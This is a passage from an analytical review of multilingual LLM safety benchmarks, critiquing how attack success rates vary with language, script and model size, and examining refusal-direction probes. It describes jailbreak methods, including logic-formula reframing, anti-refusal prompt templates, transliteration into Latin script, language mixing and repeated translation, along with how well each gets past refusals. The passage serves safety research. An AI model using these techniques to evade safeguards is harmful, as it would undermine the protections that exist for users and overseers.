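| AdvBench, all 30 pairs | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| AdvBench, 10 direct pairs | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Neither list reproduces both reported values exactly, and the team does not say which list it used. For direct requests, the difference between the families nearly disappears on HarmBench and reverses on AdvBench, where the evidence that size helps is stronger for Qwen.

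The Qwen result on HarmBench depends heavily on Swahili. The 22.5-point increase there is the second largest of the ten differences in absolute size, so it gets rank 9, and the ten ranks sum to 55. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, 66 split the ranks at least as unevenly, giving a p-value of 0.06. Without Swahili, all nine differences favour the larger model, and the p-value drops to 0.004.

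The average improvement does not fit the team's explanation either. The average HarmBench rate was almost 10 points lower for the larger Qwen model, which is twice the size of the smaller one, but only 7 points lower for the larger Llama model, which is nearly nine times the size of the smaller one. All these p-values treat the languages as independent, and the pooled ones also treat the three rates from each language as independent, so they are rough guides at best. Mazeika and colleagues had found no relation between size and safety when they tested older model families in English.

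### What invalid answers do to the rates

The AdvBench rates are all multiples of 1/520, so there, as on HarmBench, the team kept invalid answers in the total. They have the same effect on the ASR as refusals. If $u$ is the reported rate and $v$ is the share of invalid answers, the rate among valid answers is

$$\frac{u}{1-v}$$

Suppose a fifth of Llama 8B's Swahili answers were invalid, but none of its English answers were. Excluding the invalid answers would raise its Swahili rate from 45% to 56% and widen the gap with English from 39 points to 50. For direct requests, the real gaps in willingness to help may therefore be larger than those in the table.

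The same problem affects comparisons between sizes, because a small model is likely to write more nonsense in a weak language. Counting only valid answers, Qwen 7B's 17% in Swahili would rise to match Qwen 14B's 39.5% if 57% of the smaller model's answers were invalid and none of the larger model's were. That share is high but possible, since two older 7B models tested by Deng and colleagues gave invalid answers to 53% and 64% of the Swahili requests. Qwen 7B's AdvBench result narrows the range only slightly, because 36% of its Swahili answers there were harmful, so at most 64% can have been invalid.

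Atil and colleagues acknowledge that excluding invalid answers from their results could hide findings, but they do not publish the shares of answers that were invalid. The attack success rates alone therefore don't show whether Qwen 7B was refusing in Swahili or failing to write a usable answer.

### The reversal under jailbreaks

The first jailbreak, the logic jailbreak, turns the request into a logical formula and presents it as a problem in formal semantics. The team converted the English requests with GPT-4o-mini, then translated only the words inside the formula. The second, called the prompt jailbreak here, surrounds the request with fixed text that discourages refusal. For all six models, the team used the version that the jailbreak's inventors had tuned against GPT-4o.

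English was the safest language overall with direct requests but the least safe with the logic jailbreak. Telugu, among the least safe with direct requests, was the safest under both jailbreaks. Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer under direct requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The table shows which models this applies to by giving the average HarmBench rate, in percent, for the four high-resource and three low-resource languages.

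| Model | Direct, high | Direct, low | Logic, high | Logic, low | Prompt, high | Prompt, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 5.8 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 21.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama 70B | 11.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 8B | 10.8 | 49.7 | 64.5 | 37.5 | 92.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.8 | 30.2 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.1 | 36.3 | 69.5 | 27.2 | 94.9 | 72.0 |

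The reversal appears only in the open models, and under the prompt jailbreak only in the three smaller ones. Under that jailbreak, GPT-4o and Llama 70B were far less safe in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali. Llama 70B's was 47.5% in English and 23.5% in both Spanish and German, but at least 77% in each of the seven languages that Meta does not support. On AdvBench, Llama 70B's rate was 20% to 54% in the supported languages and 84% to 96% in the others. Llama 70B's results therefore match Meta's list of supported languages on both request sets, while Llama 8B's match it on only one.

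Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand high-resource languages well enough to follow an unusual prompt that their safety training has not prepared them for, but fail to follow it in weaker languages. This explanation is supported by the results for Telugu, where all four open models gave harmful answers less often to the logic jailbreak than to the plain request. For Qwen 7B the rate fell from 47.5% to 19%. The models probably could not decode the formula, since extra safety is unlikely in models that had answered the plain version. Deng and colleagues had seen an earlier sign of this in ChatGPT. When they translated the jailbreak as well as the request, its harmful answers fell most in low-resource languages. The explanation also fits the closed models, which are more capable in every language and show no reversal.

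But if the models failed to understand the jailbreak, many of their answers may have been invalid, and the reversal may be weak evidence about safety. Under the prompt jailbreak, the reversal would disappear for the three smaller models if between 17% and 24% of their low-resource answers were invalid and all their high-resource answers were valid. In Deng's tests, Llama 2 7B gave a higher share of invalid answers than that to direct requests. Under the logic jailbreak, the invalid share would have to be higher, from 28% for Qwen 14B and Llama 70B to 61% for Qwen 7B.

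Poor translation is another possible explanation. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested commercial models with longer conversations in four African languages, using both automated attacks and native speakers. The native speakers' success rate was 20 points higher in Afrikaans and about 12 points higher in isiZulu and isiXhosa, which Marx and Dunaiski take as evidence that bad translation limits jailbreaks. But people can also adapt to the model's replies, so translation may not account for the whole improvement. In Swahili, the only one of these languages that Atil and colleagues tested, the difference was one point.

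The wording of the logic jailbreak also affects the comparison. When the team replaced the words in its formulas with synonyms, which should not change their meaning, Qwen 7B's English rate changed by 31 points. Wording alone can't explain the model's 61-point gap between English and Telugu, but it could easily determine which language looks safer when the difference is 10 or 20 points.

### Adding an instruction to check the answer

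The team also tried a defence that tells the model to write its full answer, check it against a few safety rules and revise it if necessary. On direct HarmBench requests, this cut Llama 70B's attack success rate from 13.5% to 6.5% in English, but only from 49.5% to 34.5% in Telugu. It made the other three open models less safe in English, raising Qwen 7B's rate from 11.5% to 27.5%, Llama 8B's from 6% to 11.5% and Qwen 14B's from 2% to 8%. The team suggests that Qwen 7B's rate rose because the model is not good enough at following instructions. The order of the steps may also contribute, because a model that writes a harmful answer and then fails to check it properly has already given the user that answer.

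## Larger and smaller models of the same family

Atil and colleagues compared two pairs of models, and the effect of size depended on the kind of prompt. For Qwen, it also depended largely on the Swahili results. Two benchmarks from 2026 include more requests and more languages. On both, the larger model of a family usually has the lower ASR, but the results conflict on which languages benefit most from the larger model. None of the three teams reports how many answers were invalid.

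### Qwen vision-language models in ten languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Qwen vision-language models, which take a picture together with text. The models had two to eight billion parameters and came from three generations (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL). The benchmark has 100,440 harmful pairs of a picture and a question, about 10,000 in each of ten languages. The models ran at temperature 0 with answers of up to 256 tokens. GPT-5 judged the answers and agreed with human checkers on 96% of a sample in English and 91% in Finnish.

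About half of the pairs are text-driven, meaning that the question is openly harmful and the picture is harmless, such as a question about fraud with a picture of an ordinary office. In the image-driven half, the question looks innocent and the harmful content is in the picture, which shows a scene, a printed phrase or both. The team translated every question and redrew the printed phrases in each language.

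The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. Model size can't explain the drop, because the average size of the tested models stayed between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters. Within Qwen2.5-VL, however, the 7B model had a lower rate (38.2%) than the 3B model (54.8%).

Shi and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages (only English and Chinese in their study) gain more from scale, and that the gap between these and other languages therefore widens on text-driven requests. The first claim has fairly good support. In every generation, moving to a larger model cut the attack success rate by a bigger proportion in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages. The two proportions differed by 4 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 for Qwen3-VL. When the team repeated the analysis with another judge, Qwen-Guard,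 English and Chinese still gained more, but the differences were 1, 7 and 5 points.

A larger proportional cut to the lower rate does not necessarily widen the gap in percentage points. If a 50% rate falls by 36% of its value and a 60% rate falls by 30%, both lose 18 points and the gap stays at 10. The team bases its claim of a widening gap on an increase from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9, but these figures compare model generations, each averaged over its sizes.

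The published rates allow one comparison by size. The team reports separate results for Qwen2-VL 7B, so the rates for the 2B model can be calculated from those results and the average for the two models. The table also includes two larger models that the team tested separately. The gap here is the rate in the other eight languages minus the rate in English and Chinese.

| Qwen models | Text: English and Chinese (%) | Text: other eight (%) | Text gap | Image: English and Chinese (%) | Image: other eight (%) | Image gap |
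|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 73.6 | 73.9 | 0.4 | 43.3 | 35.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.0 | 66.6 | 4.6 | 43.8 | 36.3 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, average of 3B and 7B | 49.7 | 56.6 | 7.0 | 37.8 | 37.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 23.7 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 25.0 | 20.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, average of 2B, 4B and 8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 | 29.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 14.3 | 34.7 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 22.8 | −2.5 |

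On text-driven requests, the 2B version of Qwen2-VL was almost equally safe in all languages. The 7B version was 12 points safer than the 2B in English and Chinese but only 7 points safer in the other languages. Qwen3-VL 32B fits the same pattern. It was much safer than the smaller Qwen3 models in English and Chinese but hardly safer in the others.

Qwen2.5-VL 72B does not fit this pattern, because its gap was smaller than the average for the 3B and 7B, but its result is uncertain. All the rates for the 72B and the 32B correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 300 or 1,200, which suggests that the team used only 150 requests of each kind per language. With so few requests, the 72B's true gap could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 8 points.

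The grouping also hides differences between individual languages. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the text-driven rate was 77% in Finnish but 59% in Russian, slightly below the 61% in English.

### What the picture changes

On image-driven requests, most Qwen models were less safe in English and Chinese than in the other languages. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models are better at reading English and Chinese text in pictures, and therefore at working out the harmful meaning. In one of their examples, a model misread a picture with Arabic text and gave an off-topic answer, which counted as safe. Averaged over all the smaller models they tested, the rate of harmful answers was 21% for pictures without text, 35% for printed phrases, and 40% for the two together.

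Model size made almost no difference to Qwen2-VL's image-driven attack success rates. Perhaps the 7B model was better at both refusing and reading the pictures, and the two effects cancelled out, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

Even a harmless picture raises the ASR. Lingua-SafetyBench repeated the text-driven test without the picture on three models from other families. The average ASR was 19% in English and Chinese and 28% in the other languages, compared with 44% and 48% with the original pictures. The pictures therefore narrowed the gap between the two language groups from 9 points to 4. This means the benchmark's rates are not comparable with those from text-only tests, and the effect of model size on the gap might also differ without pictures.

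### Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in twelve European languages

RefusEU, a text-only benchmark introduced in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), covers two of the model families that Atil and colleagues tested. It has 1,400 test requests per language, 100 in each of 14 categories of harm. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language, mixing direct requests with mild jailbreaks that use slang, role play or an appeal to authority. Because the requests differ between languages, comparisons between model sizes are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

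Two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, labelled each answer, and GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where they disagreed. Most of the paper is about retraining models whose refusals were deliberately removed, but the table covers the ordinary instruction-tuned models. It gives their ASR in percent, with averages calculated from the rows.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
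|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| German | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| French | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Portuguese | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Average of these six | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Czech | 13.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 2.4 | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 7.4 | 23.4 | 5.1 |
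| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 4.9 | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 5.6 | 20.7 | 4.4 |
| Average of these six | 18.5 | 4.4 | 16.6 | 3.7 |

The larger Qwen model was safer than the smaller one in all twelve languages, and the larger Llama in ten. The gap between the two groups of languages shrank from 16.5 points to 2.8 for Llama and from 10.9 to 0.9 for Qwen, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues report. The first six languages had less room to improve, since a rate of 2% can't fall by more than 2 points. But their attack success rates also fell proportionally less, by 20% against 76% for Llama and 51% against 78% for Qwen.

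Part of the conflict between RefusEU and Lingua-SafetyBench comes from how they group languages. RefusEU counts French, German and Spanish as high-resource, but Lingua-SafetyBench puts them in its lower group. The six languages that improved most on average in RefusEU do not appear in Lingua-SafetyBench. RefusEU's six high-resource languages are exactly the European languages that Meta supports in Llama 3.1, so the larger Llama improved most in languages that Meta does not support. Scale does not always help high-resource languages most, and the gains depend on which languages the smaller model handles badly.

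English is again an exception for Llama. The 70B model gave 46 harmful answers to 1,400 requests, more than five times the 8B model's rate. Atil and colleagues found the same reversal on both of their lists, so it is unlikely to result from one particular set of requests.

The figures for Llama 8B have some problems. All twelve are exact multiples of 0.05%, which fits 2,000 requests rather than 1,400, so the two Llama models may not have answered quite the same list. Elsewhere in the paper, Krasnodębska and colleagues also give the 8B a rate of 13.2% instead of 2.3% in Polish, and 21.1% instead of 13.0% in Czech. With either set of figures, the 8B's average over the last six languages is about four times the 70B's.

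### Ability as a confound

A larger model usually understands and writes a weak language better than a smaller one. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a language model grade answers to 50 harmless tasks per language from 1 to 5. For fluency in Latvian, Llama 8B scored 1.7 and Llama 70B scored 3.4. In English, they scored 4.2 and 4.8. A difference in the two models' attack success rates in Latvian could therefore come from their safety training, their command of Latvian or both.

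Smaller models seem to fail to produce a usable answer more often than larger ones. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines responses that were not harmful. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, real refusals made up 70% of these responses in English but only 23% to 61% in six other languages. Most of the rest were failures to produce a usable answer. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and for closed models, refusals made up at least 70% in every language. The models came from different families, so size may not be the only cause.

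Invalid answers lower the small model's ASR, so they can't explain how much safer the larger models were in RefusEU, unless the classifiers mistook nonsense for harmful help. In Latvian, Llama 8B wrote much less fluently than Llama 70B but still had six times its ASR.

The widening gap in Lingua-SafetyBench is more vulnerable to this problem. If 6% of Qwen2-VL 2B's text-driven answers in the eight other languages were invalid, and neither model gave any other invalid answers, the 2B's gap among valid answers would be 5 points, about the same as the 7B's. Shi and colleagues suspect that the average ASR in Norwegian is low because models fail to follow instructions, and they say that their results reflect both ability and safety training.

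The effect is stronger in very small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful requests. In English, model size had almost no rank correlation with the average ASR over 12 kinds of prompt (+0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This correlation pools 15 families, and comparisons within a family are mixed. On direct requests, the ASR of Qwen3 fell from 36% at 0.6B to 20% at 14B, while Qwen2.5 stayed at 13% to 14% between 0.5B and 3B.

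Wang and colleagues also translated the requests into six languages. Models that officially support only English generally had higher attack success rates in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili, the reverse of the usual pattern. The team says the low rates in languages such as Swahili probably reflect a "capability deficit", meaning that the models could not write a coherent answer, but it did not measure this.

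### Separating refusal from failure to understand

In 2024, *The Language Barrier* proposed reporting two numbers in place of one. Its judge, GPT-4, sorted answers into harmful, harmless (a refusal) and irrelevant, which gives

$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{following rate}=1-\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

The harmful rate is the ASR over valid answers only. Multiplying it by the following rate gives the ASR over all answers. The two measures can rank languages differently. GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 28% in Kamba, a language of Kenya, and 26% in Armenian. But it followed 65% of the Kamba requests and 82% of the Armenian ones, so its ASR over all answers was lower in Kamba (18%) than in Armenian (21%).

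The same paper compares Llama 2 7B before and after Meta turned it into a chat model. In high-resource languages, the harmful rate fell from 77% to about 35%, while the following rate rose from 33% to 91%. Multiplying the two average rates gives an ASR over all answers of roughly 26% before and 32% after. Meta's training made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it gave more harmful answers overall because nearly all of its answers now addressed the request.

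Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to current models in *XL-SafetyBench*. They wrote jailbreaks about local matters in ten countries, such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits, and tested each in the country's main language. Besides the ASR, they report a Neutral-Safe Rate, the share of answers that are irrelevant or incoherent. This rate was close to zero for the ten leading international models. Among 27 models developed for particular countries, those with a lower ASR tended to have a higher Neutral-Safe Rate (correlation −0.81), which the team calls "comprehension-masked safety".

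Part of that correlation is automatic, as Choi and colleagues point out, because an answer can't be both harmful and irrelevant. Their more direct evidence is that, of seven local models with an ASR below 35%, four gave irrelevant answers more often than they refused. On the French jailbreaks, CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had an ASR of 8%, compared with 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But CroissantLLM did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, and the team discarded 100 of its 450 answers for technical faults such as garbled output. These models come from different developers, so the results show how ability distorts an ASR but not how size affects it within a family.

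### When the larger model refuses more and still has a higher ASR

The distortion can reverse a comparison of model sizes. In a hypothetical example, a small and a large model of one family each respond to the same 100 harmful requests in a language that the small model handles badly.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 24 | 70 |
| Harmful answers | 16 | 25 |
| Invalid answers | 60 | 5 |
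| ASR over all answers | 16% | 25% |
| ASR over valid answers | 40% | 26% |

The large model refuses almost three times as often as the small one, but its ASR over all answers is 9 points higher. This is because its following rate is higher by a factor of 2.4 (95% compared with 40%), while its harmful rate is lower by a factor of only 1.5. In general, the larger model has the higher ASR whenever the factor by which its following rate is higher exceeds the factor by which its harmful rate is lower.

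Leaving out invalid answers corrects the direction of the comparison, but the two percentages then cover different sets of requests. The small model's 40% comes from the 40 requests it understood, which are probably the simplest ones, and the large model's 26% comes from 95. If the large model gives 6 harmful answers to those 40 requests and 19 to the other 60, the rate on the 40 falls from 40% to 15%, a bigger improvement than the table shows. In that case, all of the increase in harmful answers comes from requests that the small model did not understand.

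Someone deciding whether to release the large model still needs the 25% figure, but testing whether refusal training works better in large models requires comparing the models on shared requests.

### What a fair comparison of sizes must report

A fair comparison uses models of one generation, with the same requests, settings and judge. For each model and language, researchers should report the number of refusals, harmful answers and invalid answers, so that readers can calculate the attack success rate over all answers and over valid ones. To calculate the rate on requests that both models understood, readers also need the label of each answer. Researchers should report direct requests and jailbreaks separately, and give the underlying rates when they describe a change in the gap between languages, because the gap can grow in percentage points while shrinking as a ratio, or the reverse.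 Human checks of the judge should include the small model's answers in its weakest languages, where harmful help is hardest to tell from nonsense.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, includes harmless requests in the same languages as a further check. The models gave more off-target answers to these requests in the African languages than in English, so part of the problem is understanding, not safety. They also refused a large share of the harmless requests, often close to half, so a high refusal rate on harmful requests may partly be over-refusal.

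*SpeechJBB* (2026) uses harmless requests to separate changes in understanding from changes in refusal in models that take spoken input. When the speech mixed two languages, the models complied with 56% of harmless requests, down from 71%, and gave more off-topic answers. Poorer understanding alone should also have reduced harmful answers, but their share rose from 16% to 21%, so the models must have become less likely to refuse. By the same reasoning, if a larger model has a higher ASR in a language but is no better at harmless requests in that language, better understanding is an unlikely explanation and weaker refusal is a more probable one.

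## Eighteen languages and four ways of writing the same request

Translating a request from English into Korean changes both the language and the script, so translation alone can't show which change makes a model less safe. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) wrote the same requests four ways in each of 18 languages. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B, then examined the models' internal activity for a cause of the safety gap between languages.

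### The four conditions

The team took 385 requests from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrase. Human reviewers checked that the two versions matched in length and sentence structure. The languages fall into four tiers by the amount of training text available.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
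| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani, Javanese |

The four conditions are:

- Translation: Google Translate puts the whole request into the other language.
- Mixed languages: the team translates only the words that distinguish the harmful request from its twin and leaves the rest in English.
- Changed script: the team translates the request and then respells it by sound, in Cyrillic letters for Spanish and French and in Latin letters for the other languages.
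- Repeated machine translation: the request goes into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again.

The models ran at temperature 0 with answers of up to 512 tokens. The team translated non-English answers back into English and gave them to WildGuard, an open safety classifier. Every answer that WildGuard did not label a refusal counted as a successful attack, which is the broadest of the ASR definitions.

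A filter removed answers that were very short, full of broken characters, or in neither English nor the language of the request. Nearly all answers passed, and Ifebi and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates reflect real safety failures rather than poor output. But the filter does not check whether an answer is related to the request, so a fluent Zulu paragraph on the wrong subject passes and counts as a successful attack.

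### Rates by tier

With plain translation, Llama's average ASR rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The Tier 4 average was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. In three of the five Tier 4 languages, Llama's ASR was nearly total, at 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu.

The 70% is probably an average over both lower tiers, because Llama's rate in Hindi, a Tier 3 language, was only 15%. For Tier 3 alone to reach 70%, its other three languages would have to average 88%. The tiers only roughly predict rates on the other models too. Swahili is in Tier 3, but its rate was 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, far above each model's Tier 4 average.

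Repeated machine translation raised some of the lower attack success rates. Llama's rose from 15% to 48% in Hindi, and Aya's from 14% to 51% in Korean. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps make the wording more natural, which makes harm harder to detect. But they also say that repeated translation causes the meaning to drift, so some requests may have become harmless.

### Script as a separate variable

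Changing the script to Latin letters had the largest effect. Llama's attack success rate in Hindi rose from 15% to 99%, and Aya's in Korean from 14% to 98%. The language and its resource level were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the rise. In Chinese, a Tier 1 language, Llama's rate with Latin letters was 97%, the same as its rate for plain translation into Zulu.

Other studies find that models handle harmful requests worse in Latin letters. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four closed models let more harmful requests through to a tool when the Hindi and Chinese were written in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (2026) asked six language models to classify requests instead of answering them. They labelled as safe 47% of the unsafe requests in Bangla script and 63% in Latin letters, so the script affects whether models recognise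 harm as well as whether they refuse.

A model that fails to refuse a request does not necessarily give a harmful answer. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 AdvBench requests in three ways: Arabic in the Latin letters and digits that people use online, Hindi in a fixed Latin spelling, and English with digits in place of some letters. A judge sorted the answers of ten open models into refusals, on-topic answers, off-topic answers and unusable text. The table gives the results, in percent, for the two models that Ifebi and colleagues also tested. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

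| Rewriting | Model | Refused, usual script | Refused, rewritten | On topic, rewritten | Off topic or unusable, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic in Latin letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 12 | 9 | 79 |
| Arabic in Latin letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 12 | 5 | 83 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 9 | 25 | 66 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 90 | 24 | 12 | 64 |
| English with digits | Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 46 | 2 | 52 |
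| English with digits | Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 28 | 0 | 72 |

Under the rule that Ifebi and colleagues used, Llama's ASR on rewritten Hindi would be 91%, close to the 99% they reported. But only a quarter of its answers were on topic, and not all of those were harmful. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in at most 4.5% of answers for any combination of model and rewriting. Bin Safi capped most answers at 96 tokens, which could cut off harmful content that comes later, but the share stayed at or below 4% in a smaller test with 256 tokens. The rates of 97% to 99% in *Minionese* are therefore good evidence that models stop refusing when the script changes, but weak evidence that they give harmful help.

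When requests were respelled in Latin letters, Aya and Qwen both had an attack success rate of 0% in Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on script, but a fault in preparing or scoring these requests is more likely than a sudden gain in safety. Both languages, like ten others in the benchmark, already use Latin letters, so respelling should change little beyond accents. At temperature 0, nearly identical requests should get similar answers, yet Qwen's rate in Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% to 0%.

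### Mixing languages

Attack success rates varied less across the tiers for mixed requests. In Tier 4, Llama's rate was 85% in Zulu, 82% in Yoruba and 46% in Guarani, and Aya's was 62%, 62% and 42%. Ifebi and colleagues call mixed requests the most effective condition in Tier 4. That may be true of Aya, but Llama had higher rates in Zulu and Yoruba with plain translation.

Their explanation is that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language. But the translated words are always the harmful ones, so a model that can't read Guarani effectively receives an English request with its harmful part missing. It may give a harmless answer to the rest, which would count as a successful attack.

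Testing this requires a version with the instruction translated and the harmful part left in English. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared that version with one where only the harmful part was translated, using 190 harmful requests in Chinese and Spanish. In three of the four comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the refusal rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the harmful part was translated, but none of these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Mistral Small 4 showed a clearer difference of 13.7 points in Spanish, while GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every version.

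Which words are translated can therefore matter, at least for some models. But the harmful part is usually longer than the instruction, so the amount of foreign text could also explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested only high-resource languages, in which the models could probably read both parts.

### Reported figures that conflict

Ifebi and colleagues report a sharp drop between Tiers 2 and 3 in the share they label "refuse", from 75% to 31% for Llama and from 88% to 50% for Qwen. These appear to be shares of language-and-condition combinations rather than answers. Each tier has 16 combinations, and 12, 5, 14 and 8 out of 16 round to these four percentages.

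Counting each combination as either "refuse" or "comply" can make a gradual change look sudden. With a cut-off at 50%, a combination whose ASR rises from 45% to 55% would switch from "refuse" to "comply". The team reports that almost no combinations were mixed, but several of its published rates are between 40% and 62%.

The team labels 95% of Aya's Tier 4 results "comply", which doesn't fit either reading. As a share of combinations, 95% would be 19 of 20, but Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic in the changed script both had an ASR of 0%, so at most 18 could qualify. It can't be a share of answers either, because Aya's average for plain translation was about 35%, and given the other published Tier 4 rates, its average over all four conditions could be at most 67%.

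For Qwen, the team reports changed-script rates below the English baseline by 38 points for Yoruba, 44 for Scottish Gaelic and 48 for Russian. The first two gaps are inconsistent, because the rates in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic were both 0%, which implies two different English baselines, 38% and 44%. The Russian gap requires a baseline of at least 48%, but Atil and colleagues measured 0.6% for this model in English on AdvBench.

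These errors weaken the claims about a sharp threshold and about requests that are safer than in English, but they do not affect the rates for individual languages, such as Llama's rise from 15% to 99% in Hindi.

### How harm could register without triggering a refusal

Ifebi and colleagues next ask whether a model that fails to refuse a harmful request has still detected the harm. As a model processes a request, each layer represents the text so far as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. The team records these activations just before the answer begins.

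They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the model's activations as input, to tell harmful requests from matched harmless ones. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3, even in languages with a high attack success rate. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell towards 0.5 in the late layers.

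The explanation also needs a refusal direction. Arditi and others had shown in 2024 that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in the space of activations. Ifebi and colleagues calculated it from English requests as

$$\hat r=\frac{\bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{answered}}\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over the requests that the model refused or answered. They assume that the model refuses a request $x$ when its activation $h(x)$ reaches far enough in this direction:

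$$\hat r\cdot h(x)>\tau$$

In an invented example with a threshold $\tau$ of 5, harmful requests score 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless ones score 1 in both. A probe could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in either language, but the model would refuse the harmful ones only in English. Ifebi and colleagues propose that this failure is common in Tier 3 languages. In the weakest Tier 4 languages, they think the model often doesn't detect the harm at all.

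Some of their measurements fit this account. For Qwen, harmful and harmless requests were 9.7 units apart in English and 5.3 in the other languages, measured along a refined version of the refusal direction. The distances were 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. In Tier 4, the distances were close to zero.

All of this evidence is correlational, which the paper lists as a limitation. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about harm, but a probe may use information that the model ignores. Across languages, the correlation between the strength of the harm signal and the strength of the refusal signal was negative for Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68) but positive for Qwen (+0.53), which makes it harder to explain all three models with one account. The probes were also tested only on plain translations, so their results don't test the explanations for changed scripts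 and mixed languages.

The team also found that the directions marking harm in English and in Tier 4 languages were 85 to 90 degrees apart, and concluded that harmful requests in these languages barely activate the refusal direction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so a probe that had learned mostly noise would give the same angle.

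### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and wrote a second, culturally adapted version of each harmful request. For each language the team subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for harmful ones, and compared the result with its English equivalent:

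$$\text{retained}=\frac{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{English}}\cdot r_{\text{English}}}\times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that a harmful request in language $\ell$ moves the activations as far along the English direction as the same request in English does. Nearly all the values were below 10%, and several were negative. Swahili on Llama was the exception, at 27%. The adapted requests gave similar values, so cultural wording was not the main cause of the weak signal.

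These results fit the idea that the signal is too weak to trigger refusal, but they are also correlational. If the retained signal largely determined how often a model refuses, Llama should be much safer in Swahili than Qwen2.5, which retained −1%. Atil and colleagues found no such advantage on HarmBench or AdvBench, although invalid answers may have lowered Qwen's attack success rates.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

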